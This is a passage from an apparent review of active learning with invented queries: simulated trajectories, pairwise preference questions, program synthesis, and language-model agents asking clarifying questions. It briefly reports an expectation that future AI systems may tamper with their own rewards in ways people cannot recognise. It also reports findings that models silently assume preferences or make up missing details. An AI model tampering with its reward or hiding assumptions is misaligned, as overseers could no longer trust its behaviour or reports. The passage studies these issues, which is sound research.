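The weight λ sets the trade-off between realistic and informative queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one trajectory has a usefulness of 5 and a log-likelihood of −20, while another has a usefulness of 3 and a log-likelihood of −4. The second is about nine million times as likely. The two score equally at λ = 0.125. At λ = 0.1, the first scores higher, by 3 to 2.6, and at λ = 0.2, the second scores higher, by 2.2 to 1.

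### How much realism is best?

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST only with simulated users, programs that had the correct labels or could calculate them. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. During training it always started near the goal, so it almost never came across the trap, but in the final test it started near the trap.

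ReQueST could ask about any position in the square. It learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other learners, which asked only about trajectories from the training environment, produced agents that failed 75% of the time. The researchers had designed this test to favour invented queries. When the agents started from the original point instead, ReQueST did no better than the other learners and sometimes did worse. The same was true in a test with handwritten digits when the learner faced no unfamiliar ones. Invented queries therefore helped most when the agent would later face situations missing from its training.

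The best value of λ also depended on the task. As the researchers had intended, setting λ to zero worked for the square, but requiring realistic movements did not. For digits, an intermediate value was best. In the racing game, the learner did best when every frame had to follow from the previous one according to its model of the game.

At first, the racing queries were incomprehensible even with a large λ. Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real frame and restrict how later frames could be built. A likelihood score is evidently an imperfect measure of whether a person can understand a clip.

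The simulated users also make unrealistic queries seem less of a problem than they are. In the digit test, the "user" was a classifier, which will name a digit however grainy the image is. With real people, the best λ for digits would probably be higher.

### Asking people about simulated clips

Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional game where the agent had to collect up to three apples without falling off the edge of an arena. Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. The researchers used the recordings to train a simulator. Other contractors then watched short clips from the simulator and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was.

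The first 500 clips came from random actions. The learner constructed another 200 by searching for actions that would lead to very high or very low predicted rewards. Judging all 700 took ten hours. The clips had to stay coherent for people to give useful answers, so the researchers trained the simulator to predict many steps ahead instead of one.

The finished agent collected two apples on average and had between 3 and 20 times fewer accidents in training than one trained by ordinary trial and error. The ordinary agent collected all three apples, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times. All of ReQueST's training accidents were mistakes contractors made while exploring.

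This is much stronger evidence that people can judge invented behaviour than the simulated tests provide. However, the contractors had clear instructions to score the agent by its distance from the nearest visible apple and to give negative scores near danger. They were mostly estimating distances, so the experiment didn't test whether people have settled views about more ambiguous behaviour.

People can also create the hypothetical behaviour themselves. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST needs a lot of computation to construct each query, which keeps the person waiting. In their method, a user plays a driving game inside a learned simulator for a few minutes and can crash without consequences. The program then picks pairs of clips from these sessions, and the user says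 which clip is better and whether safety was the reason. Preferences based on safety can count for more in training than others.

In experiments with real users, this greatly reduced computing time compared with other ways of producing clips, and sometimes improved the agent's driving. The clips should also be easier to follow, because a person steered the car. But people will demonstrate only the dangers they think of. Reddy and colleagues developed ReQueST partly because users may not anticipate everything an agent could do.

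All these methods depend on the simulator. *RENEW* (2026) describes an agent in a maze whose simulator lets it pass through walls. A person comparing two clips by how quickly the agent gets out might well prefer the one with the impossible shortcut, and that answer would reinforce the simulator's error. *RENEW* proposes asking people which clip is more physically plausible and using their answers to correct the simulator. An impossible input would normally be a bad query, but it is useful here because the question is whether it is possible.

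### Comparing two invented trajectories

People often find it hard to give behaviour a score. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts rating the safety of a driving manoeuvre from 1 to 10 with saying which of two manoeuvres is safer. Comparing them doesn't require the person to keep to a consistent scale.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that constructs both manoeuvres from scratch. It searches for a pair of trajectories that the vehicle could physically follow, so the person never has to judge an impossible motion. In simulated driving, it learned faster than methods that chose comparisons without regard to their usefulness or did not construct their own. The researchers also tried it with real people.

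A comparison is much like a membership query about a pair of trajectories, with "first" and "second" as the labels. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars. If Φ(A) lists the features of trajectory A and ω lists the weights that the person gives them, the person should prefer A to B when ω · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) is positive. Each comparison therefore divides the possible weights along a hyperplane, and the answer indicates which side the person's weights are on. People sometimes answer inconsistently, so the method lowers the probability of the weights on the other side instead of ruling them out.

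The program chooses the pair expected to remove the largest volume of possible weights. This criterion, called *volume removal*, resembles bisection and has a similar weakness.

### When the best question is a tie

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If the preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, splitting the range in half produces a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which most people couldn't tell apart.

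They also proved that showing the person two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under volume removal. For two options, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the two answers, where the learner averages each probability over all the weights it considers possible. The score peaks at 0.5 when both averages are 50%. This can happen because half of the possible users would firmly choose one option and half the other, or because every possible user would choose at random, as with identical trajectories.

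Bıyık and colleagues propose maximising *information gain* instead. This is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that the person would have when giving it, measured in bits. The following invented example shows the difference. The robot thinks it equally likely that its user wants slow movements or fast ones, and it can ask one of three questions:

| Comparison | Chance that a user who likes slow movements picks the first | Chance that a user who likes fast movements picks the first | Volume removal score | Information gain |
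|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 or 8 metres per second | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |
| Carry the plate or drop it | 95% | 95% | 0.095 | 0 bits |

Volume removal rates the first two questions equally. In both cases, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. For the first, the person is just as uncertain, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For the second, the person's uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.71 bits. If the person picks 8 metres per second, the probability that they like fast movements rises from 50% to 95%. The third question is just as easy as the second but has no value, because everyone would give the same answer.

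Volume removal had worked in practice despite this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best pair usually stops at a reasonably good pair before it reaches the useless optimum.

The researchers compared the two criteria with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in a mixed order, without knowing which method produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistency, so answers may be less reliable in everyday use.

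Their method can also let the user answer "about equal". With the setting they used in simulations, the model of the user assigns this answer a 46% probability when two trajectories are equally good, and assigns 27% to each trajectory. The extra option reduced the number of wrong answers in these simulations, much as abstention does near a boundary.

As with bisection, the easy questions eventually run out, and most of those left are between nearly tied options. In the simulations, choosing questions by information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early queries, which fits this pattern. Bıyık and colleagues therefore assign each question a burden, such as the person's time, and stop when no question is worth its burden.

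Information gain and ReQueST's likelihood term protect against different kinds of unanswerable query. Bıyık and colleagues calculate the person's uncertainty only from the rewards of the two options, so a comparison counts as easy if the rewards are far apart, even if one of the clips is unrecognisable. ReQueST penalises unrealistic clips but not borderline ones, and one of its four criteria tends to favour borderline clips. A method that used both terms could in principle avoid both problems.

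### Making comparisons easier to answer

Recent research still treats near-identical options as a serious problem. *DAPPER* (2025) reports a test in which people were asked which of two robot behaviours was closer to a target. When the behaviours were very similar, people called about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. If they had had to guess on the pairs they called indistinguishable, their overall accuracy on the most similar pairs could have been as low as about 62%.

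One solution is to prefer options that look different. *SENIOR* (2025) favours pairs of clips with clearly different motion. *CLARIFY* (2025) uses records of which comparisons people found ambiguous to learn a map of behaviour, in which clips that people can easily distinguish are far apart. It then selects comparisons that should be clear. Both approaches make sense at the start of learning, but they could teach the robot little about close trade-offs, such as how much extra time a passenger would accept for a smoother ride.

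Clips can also differ in too many ways at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature in each query an attention level, which represents how strongly that feature will influence the person's answer. The robot sets these levels before it asks, then searches for two trajectories that differ mainly in the features it needs to learn about. The levels are assumptions, so the robot may draw the wrong conclusion if the person was looking at something else.

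*CRED* (2026) goes further by having the robot invent the surroundings as well as the two trajectories. The same path can cross different terrain in different environments, so the robot can test preferences that a fixed environment would never reveal. The person may also have more to take in before answering.

In control engineering, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) compares a method that selects pairs from a fixed collection with one that constructs new pairs using the current controller. In numerical tests, both could do better than random sampling and came closer to the results of a much larger set of comparisons.

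Many tests still use simulated users, although some are now less perfect than those of 2019. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), the simulated users can skip a comparison, call two similar clips equal, or give a wrong answer. But the clips' rewards determine when they skip or call a tie, so they don't simulate a person who can't tell what a clip shows. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of methods that learn from people's rankings of robot behaviour. They argue that researchers have concentrated on how quickly and accurately a robot learns and overlooked what users expect from the process of answering.

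### Is behaviour harder to judge than an image?

Unlike the blended digits of 1992, invented behaviour can be easy to understand even when it is unusual. People don't need to have seen a particular car leave a particular road to know that it is a bad outcome.

People can also use their knowledge of how objects move. *RENEW* notes that even infants expect objects to be solid and to persist over time, and that adults can readily spot implausible changes. This knowledge helps people notice when a simulator has gone wrong, but it also means that a clip can fail even if every frame is clear. For example, a car that jumps from one side of a wall to the other may look normal in each frame.

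Behaviour is also harder to judge than a digit. Most readers usually agree on what a digit is, but a trajectory has no obvious score. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) gives this as a reason for using comparisons. People comparing two clips needn't give a score, but they must watch both and weigh several features against one another.

Judging behaviour also takes longer. Rahtz and colleagues estimated that each clip took about 90 seconds, although their totals imply closer to 50. Schumann and Rehbein's annotator needed only a few seconds for a typical sentence. The difference in time per value is smaller, because each curve supplied dozens of reward values instead of a single label.

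The hardest cases are those where the clip doesn't show the consequences. Reddy and colleagues mention managing public transport and planning a sequence of drug treatments, where a person may be unable to tell whether the agent is doing well. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor. The behaviour is safe until the robot lets go, so a person has no nearly unsafe moments to mark as a warning. They also expect that future AI systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways that people can't recognise. A more realistic clip would not help with this, because the person could see everything in it and still approve.

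## Do language-model agents ask people about cases that make no sense?

Language-model agents can ask people about cases that make no sense, but no published study appears to measure how often they do. These agents use a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software. When an instruction is unclear, an agent can invent a case where two readings of the instruction lead to different actions, then ask the user what should happen.

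Suppose a company tells an expense-approval agent to refund meals on business trips. This could mean every meal an employee buys during a trip, or only meals the employee would not otherwise have bought. To find out which the company means, the agent asks a manager about an employee who attends a conference in her own apartment building and eats at the restaurant downstairs, as she does every night. The company should pay for these dinners under the first reading but not the second, so a reliable answer would settle the question.

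This is a membership query, and it has the same weakness as a query about a blend of two digits. Two reasonable readings usually agree about everyday cases, so the case that best separates them may never occur.

Querying by a language-model agent differs from Lang and Baum's experiment in what the person sees and can say. The blends in that experiment looked wrong, but a language model can describe an absurd situation in an ordinary sentence. Unrecognisable queries have therefore become rare, while impossible and borderline ones are still as easy to produce. The manager can also respond in more ways than a person with a mouse. She can reply that nobody would hold a conference there, but she may instead make up a preference on the spot, which the agent can't easily distinguish from a view she already held.

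### Asking people to judge invented cases

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4 question people about what they wanted. They call this *generative active task elicitation* (GATE) and tested three types of query:

- invented cases for the person to judge, such as a made-up email address that a website might accept or reject
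- yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health
- open-ended questions, such as what the person does in their free time and why

For an invented case, Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to generate the edge case that would reveal the most beyond what it had already asked. GPT-4 did not calculate how useful a query would be. Li and colleagues describe these cases as easy to answer, but the prompt in their appendix doesn't specify that they must be easy to answer or possible in real life. The prompt for the other two types of query does specify short questions without unexplained jargon.

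The researchers preregistered their analysis and recruited 388 people, each of whom used one method for up to five minutes. The three tasks were to predict which articles a person would like to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings they would accept as email addresses. Each person then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from what they had said earlier. For comparison, some people wrote a description of their preferences instead. In the article task, others labelled real news articles, chosen either at random or by a pool-based method.

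| Task | Compared with asking nothing | Compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three query types gave better predictions | Better than labelling real articles, especially with open-ended questions |
| Stealing bread | All three query types gave better predictions | No significant difference from written descriptions |
| Email addresses | Only invented cases gave significantly better predictions | Better than written descriptions, which slightly worsened the predictions |

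Invented cases seem to have suited email addresses because people can judge a short string by looking at it. People also had trouble stating their own rules, and a concrete case can remind them of something they would have forgotten to mention. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the article task, people rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but at 3.9 after seeing the test articles.

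In one of the transcripts, GPT-4 asked about the address user@subdomain.example.com. The person accepted it but remarked that "example.com" was "a bit weird", which a learner that recorded only labels would have missed. The internet's administrators reserve that domain for documentation, so no real customer would have such an address.

In another transcript, GPT-4 asked whether it is ethical to steal bread if you can afford it but the store is closed. The person said no, because stealing it would mean damaging the store. The question had not mentioned damage, so the person had apparently imagined a break-in, and the answer may reflect a view about break-ins rather than about taking bread. Participants could skip questions but were instructed not to ask any of their own, because the chatbot couldn't reply.

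Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after talking to GPT-4 with the share among people who had only written a description, and found no noticeable difference. This suggests that the questions didn't steer people towards particular answers, but it doesn't show that people held their preferences beforehand. The shares could also stay the same if people improvised their answers, with some saying yes and others no.

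The researchers wrote the bread scenarios and email addresses themselves, so the scores for those tasks don't reflect how often each case would come up in practice. A method that is good at asking about unusual cases may score higher on a test full of them than it would in practice. The researchers also had no pool of real examples for these two tasks, so they could compare inventing cases with choosing real ones only for articles.

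### Inputs on which two programs disagree

Software that writes programs from examples faced this problem before language models did. Several programs may fit the examples that a user has given and still behave differently elsewhere. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe a way to choose between them with a *distinguishing input*:

1. The learner finds a program that fits all the examples so far.
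2. An automatic solver looks for another program that also fits them, and for an input on which the two programs disagree.
3. The learner asks for the correct result on that input and adds it to the examples.
4. The learner repeats the process until the solver can find no other program that fits.

*Specifications* (2024) suggests having a language model generate several programs from one request and showing the user where their results differ. For instance, one program that searches a list of names might treat "Smith" and "smith" as the same, while another might not. A user who sees this difference will realise that the request should have mentioned capital letters.

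The solver can return any input that separates the programs, even one that nobody would type, such as a name containing 400 spaces. Jha and Seshia note that the oracle is sometimes a human user, but their theory assumes that every response is correct.

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that people make mistakes when they label complicated inputs, such as large tables or photographs of crowds. Their tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary input in words and offers a choice of results. In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She edits one photograph to show what she wants, but several programs would produce the same edit. Socrates then describes an imaginary photograph of three people: Alice, who is blonde and smiling; X, who is smiling but not blonde and stands furthest left; and Y, who is blonde but not smiling.

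| Program | Faces left clear | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice | "Only Alice" |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X | "Alice and Person X" |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y | "Alice and Person Y" |
| Blur everyone except the person furthest left | X | "None of the above" |

Socrates scores a question's usefulness by the share of programs that even the least helpful answer would rule out. With these four programs, any answer rules out three, so the score is 0.75. If one answer were consistent with nine of twelve programs, the score would be 0.25. Socrates also penalises complexity, such as the number of conditions in the description. This resembles ReQueST's penalty for unlikely trajectories, but it favours simple questions rather than plausible ones. A question about a six-year-old loan applicant with thirty years of employment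 would incur little penalty, because the case takes only two conditions to describe.

Socrates found the intended program in every test, while earlier methods of choosing examples failed on up to 36% of them. Users also answered its questions 38% more accurately. This is good evidence that people can judge an input that doesn't exist if the description includes only the features that matter. However, Barnaby and colleagues aimed to reduce labelling work, and these comparisons don't show how people respond to an input that could never occur.

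The list of answers could also hide a person's confusion. In the example, "None of the above" is the correct choice for someone who wants to blur everyone except the person furthest left. If Alice chose it because the photograph made no sense to her, Socrates would discard the program she wanted. A separate option for "this couldn't happen" would prevent this mistake.

*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) studies the rules that decide which traffic a network lets through. When a language model adds a rule that overlaps with an old one, it can't determine which should take priority, so the paper's prototype asks the user. Some rule lists in a large cloud network had hundreds of overlaps, and administrators can face far more than they have time to settle. An overlap can matter a great deal, or it can concern traffic that no machine ever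 sends. An agent that could distinguish the two could save the administrator many pointless questions. Mondal and colleagues tested their prototype only on a small artificial workload.

### How often do agents ask unanswerable questions?

Most researchers have worried that agents ask too few questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored language models on whether they asked for clarification when they needed it. The average was 24.2%. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest at the time scored between 62% and 81%. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask the user about it. Among the tests that *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews, one found that agents tend to make up missing details instead of asking for them, and another found that ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation.

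These tests measure whether a model asks at all, or whether it asks when the answer would matter. They don't measure how many of its questions a person could not answer. A model that starts asking more questions could score better even if some of the new ones were about impossible cases.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, come closest to such a count. They gave agents vague versions of programming and research tasks and let them question a simulated user, a language model that could see the precise version. The simulated user sorted each question into one of three groups:

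| Effort | What happens | Effect on the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The precise version contains the answer | Bonus of 0.05 if every question is of this kind |
| Medium | The user thinks about it and replies "I don't know" or similar | Penalty of 0.1 per question |
| High | The user would have to do extra work, such as reading code | Penalty of 0.5 per question |

During training, the average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, mostly because the agent asked more low-effort questions. The number of medium-effort questions rose at first and then fell, so the agent evidently learned to avoid some questions that its user couldn't answer. Without these penalties, both medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

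The medium-effort group includes more than questions that make no sense. A simulated user may say "I don't know" to a sensible question because the task description doesn't cover it. The penalty for a question with no answer is also only a fifth of the penalty for one that takes work. This is reasonable if the user always admits to not knowing, but a person who makes up an answer can do more damage than one who has to look something up.

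### What questions do people accept?

Sun and colleagues also tested their agent and two others on 100 tasks with 33 people who had programming experience. Their agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two, and people considered the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. People often said that the other agents asked too few, so they evidently don't mind being asked questions.

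Some participants complained that the trained agent asked too many questions or overly general ones, and that it kept asking without making progress when details were unavailable. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, even though training penalized them. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to differences between simulated and real users. Participants could see the full problem description and a correct solution, so ordinary users might have been able to answer fewer of the questions.

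*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of software that questions users as it generates an interface for them, found signs that users' reactions varied more between people than between tasks. Its three-day follow-up had only three participants, so it can't show how common each attitude is. A single limit on the number or strangeness of questions is unlikely to suit everyone.

Even sensible questions can have an unwanted effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, which the researchers had screened to make sure they concerned real choices. People who answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the assistant's recommendations and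 accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement.

People were especially likely to accept an error on a topic that the assistant had asked about. For example, it might ask whether the user wants to install the lock or have someone else do it, then follow that choice but miss the required installation date. An invented case could create a similar impression of care. After discussing the conference in detail, the manager may assume that the agent now understands the policy and check its decisions less closely. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, since none of their questions was absurd.

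The worry about improvised preferences also remains hard to test. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated users who only answered questions with others who volunteered their preferences. Models often succeeded nearly 100% of the time with those who volunteered, but the paper cautions that real users are rarely that aware of what they want. A simulated user has a fixed list of preferences, but the manager may have no view about the conference until somebody asks. Asking her about the same case again a few weeks later would help to show whether she had a settled view, as it did for students who judged borderline examples of furniture and sports.

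### When a language model answers for the person

Testing questions on people is slow, so researchers often use language models as stand-in users. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one instructed to answer only what the agent asks, push back on vague questions and say when a question is irrelevant. This is better than a stand-in that always cooperates, but it refuses because its prompt tells it to, and real users may be more patient or more easily confused. The instructions also include no rule for questions that are relevant but impossible to answer.

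Li and colleagues had GPT-4 stand in for their participants by playing characters such as a surgeon who runs marathons. The query methods that worked best with these characters were generally also the best with people on the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not on the one about stealing bread. In that task, a typical character had only a one-line description, such as a follower of Kant's ethics. It is also the task where people are most likely to have to work out what they think as they answer. Simulated participants can therefore be adequate for questions of taste or format but fail on moral questions, where invented cases would reveal the most.

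Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice that a preference is undetermined. In an invented example of one of their tasks, a person ranks four items from best to worst as laptop, phone, watch and book. Would they rather have the laptop and the book, or the phone and the watch? The ranking doesn't settle this, because the first pair contains both the best item and the worst. Somebody who badly needs a laptop could choose differently from somebody who already owns one.

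All four models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always chose the set with the single best item, even when that set contained one item and the other contained twenty. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. A developer who read only the answers would think the person's preference was clear.

Offering "not enough information" as an option helped, though not always. In questions about partial rankings, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at identifying undetermined cases, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to select that option when the ranking did determine the answer. On the same kind of question, GPT-5.2 tended to stop too early and answer that two items couldn't be compared when a chain of stated preferences linked them. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that a model will answer "I don't know" to the same questions that a person would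 find unanswerable.

Hosseini and colleagues used clear questions with missing information, not meaningless ones. But a model that fills a gap in a simple ranking may well do the same for an impossible expense claim. It could explain why the company should refund dinners at the conference downstairs, and sound as reasonable as it would about an ordinary hotel. If an agent tests its questions on such a model instead of a person, nearly all of them will seem answerable.

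### Checking whether an invented case is realistic

An agent could instead filter its cases for realism before showing them to anyone. *PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured realism while generating questions that an online shopping assistant would answer badly. The questions had to resemble real shoppers' questions, since a failure on a bizarre one would matter little to a shop. Models from three families rated each question's realism from 1 to 5, and their average rating had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings. Experts also rated a sample from 1 to 3.

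The table compares real questions with those from PQR and four other methods. GEPA and ACE improve the instructions given to the model that writes the questions, TAP and PAIR repeatedly rewrite the questions themselves, and PQR does both.

| Source of questions | Average rating by models (1–5) | Average rating by experts (1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 4.51 | 2.69 |
| PQR | 3.66 | 2.50 |
| GEPA | 3.81 | 2.24 |
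| ACE | 2.66 | 1.66 |
| TAP | 2.31 | 1.55 |
| PAIR | 1.83 | 1.51 |

The models and the experts largely agree on the order, but the models rank GEPA above PQR and the experts rank PQR above GEPA. A score like this is useful for removing the least natural questions but less reliable for choosing between two fairly good ones.

A question can sound natural even if the situation it describes is unrealistic. The models rated how human-like each question was, and a manager could easily have written the sentence about the conference. To catch that case, a model would have to estimate separately how often such a claim occurs.

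Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, give some idea of how unreliable models' judgements about data can be. They showed models tables of 20 census records and asked whether each table was real or artificial. On one dataset, a small Llama model called 98.3% of the tables real. On another, which used number codes instead of words, it called every table artificial. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes in the reported results for tables shown on their own. But when the researchers added summary statistics for the second dataset, it mistook every artificial table from one generator for a real one.

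The models' stated confidence averaged between 82% and 99% whether they were right or wrong. Most results come from about ten tables each, because many planned requests to the models failed, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the same model made two opposite errors, so a company that wants an agent to filter invented claims should first test the filter on its own records, with real and invented claims mixed together.

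Real records can also supply the edge cases. *Co-DETECT* (2025) has a language model label a user's own collection of texts and flag those that are hard to classify. It then groups similar ones so that the user can decide how to treat each group. In its user study, 80% of participants normally looked for such cases by reading through part of their data, and 70% already knew of some. Searching past expense claims this way would find only claims that somebody had made, and it would show how common each kind was. It would miss new situations, which is a usual drawback of choosing from a pool.

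### Which claim should the expense agent ask about?

The example below uses invented probabilities to compare two questions the agent could ask about refunding meals. The agent assigns equal probability to the broad and narrow readings.

One question is about the conference in the employee's own building, which comes up once in 100,000 claims. The other is about an employee on a day trip who buys a sandwich at the station and would have bought one near the office anyway. That case comes up once in 20 claims, but it separates the readings less well, because a manager who holds the narrow reading might still refund the sandwich if station prices are high.

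| | Conference dinner | Station sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 100,000 claims | 1 in 20 claims |
| Chance of a yes on the broad reading | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of a yes on the narrow reading | 0% | 30% |
| Information from a fully reliable answer | 1 bit | 0.30 bits |
| Chance that the answer reflects the manager's real view | 70% | 95% |
| Information after allowing for unreliable answers | 0.12 bits | 0.23 bits |

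The table measures information gain the same way Bıyık and colleagues did for robots. Here, an unreliable answer is the opposite of the one the manager would give after careful thought.

An agent that considered only how well a case separates the readings would choose the conference. Accounting for how reliably the manager can answer puts the sandwich first, because the manager deals with sandwiches every week and has never considered a conference at somebody's home. Multiplying each resulting figure by how often the claim occurs then puts the sandwich ahead by nearly 10,000 to 1.

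That product undervalues the conference question, since the manager's answer might also tell the agent how to treat more common claims. If the answer applied fully to those claims, how often the conference comes up would not matter, and the sandwich question would score only about twice as high. The conference would then be the better question if the manager's answer reflected her real view at least 78% of the time. But the answer may not apply to other claims, because she might refuse the dinners only because the whole arrangement looks suspicious. The agent would then wrongly conclude that she holds the narrow reading.

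The agent should also let her say that the case wouldn't happen. That reply gives no information about the two readings, but the agent can use it to avoid similar cases, much as the relevance classifier helped avoid smudged digits.

High stakes can justify a question about a rare claim. In 100,000 claims, the agent will see about 5,000 sandwiches and one conference. If it is equally unsure about both, a mistake about the conference has to cost 5,000 times as much as a mistake about a sandwich before the conference matters more in total. If each wrong decision about a sandwich costs $10, the threshold is $50,000. A mistake about a few dinners won't reach this, but a mistake about an equally rare claim might, such as a $400 meal for an official who is about to rule on the company's licence, because refunding it could break a law against bribery.

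An agent should ask about a rare case like this in advance if the case could happen, if somebody can answer reliably, and if the agent would have to act before it could ask. For the official's dinner, the person to ask is probably a lawyer, not the manager. An expense agent can usually hold a claim for a day, so it can wait until somebody claims such a dinner and then ask about it, with the actual names and receipt. An agent that has to approve or block card payments within seconds needs the answer beforehand.
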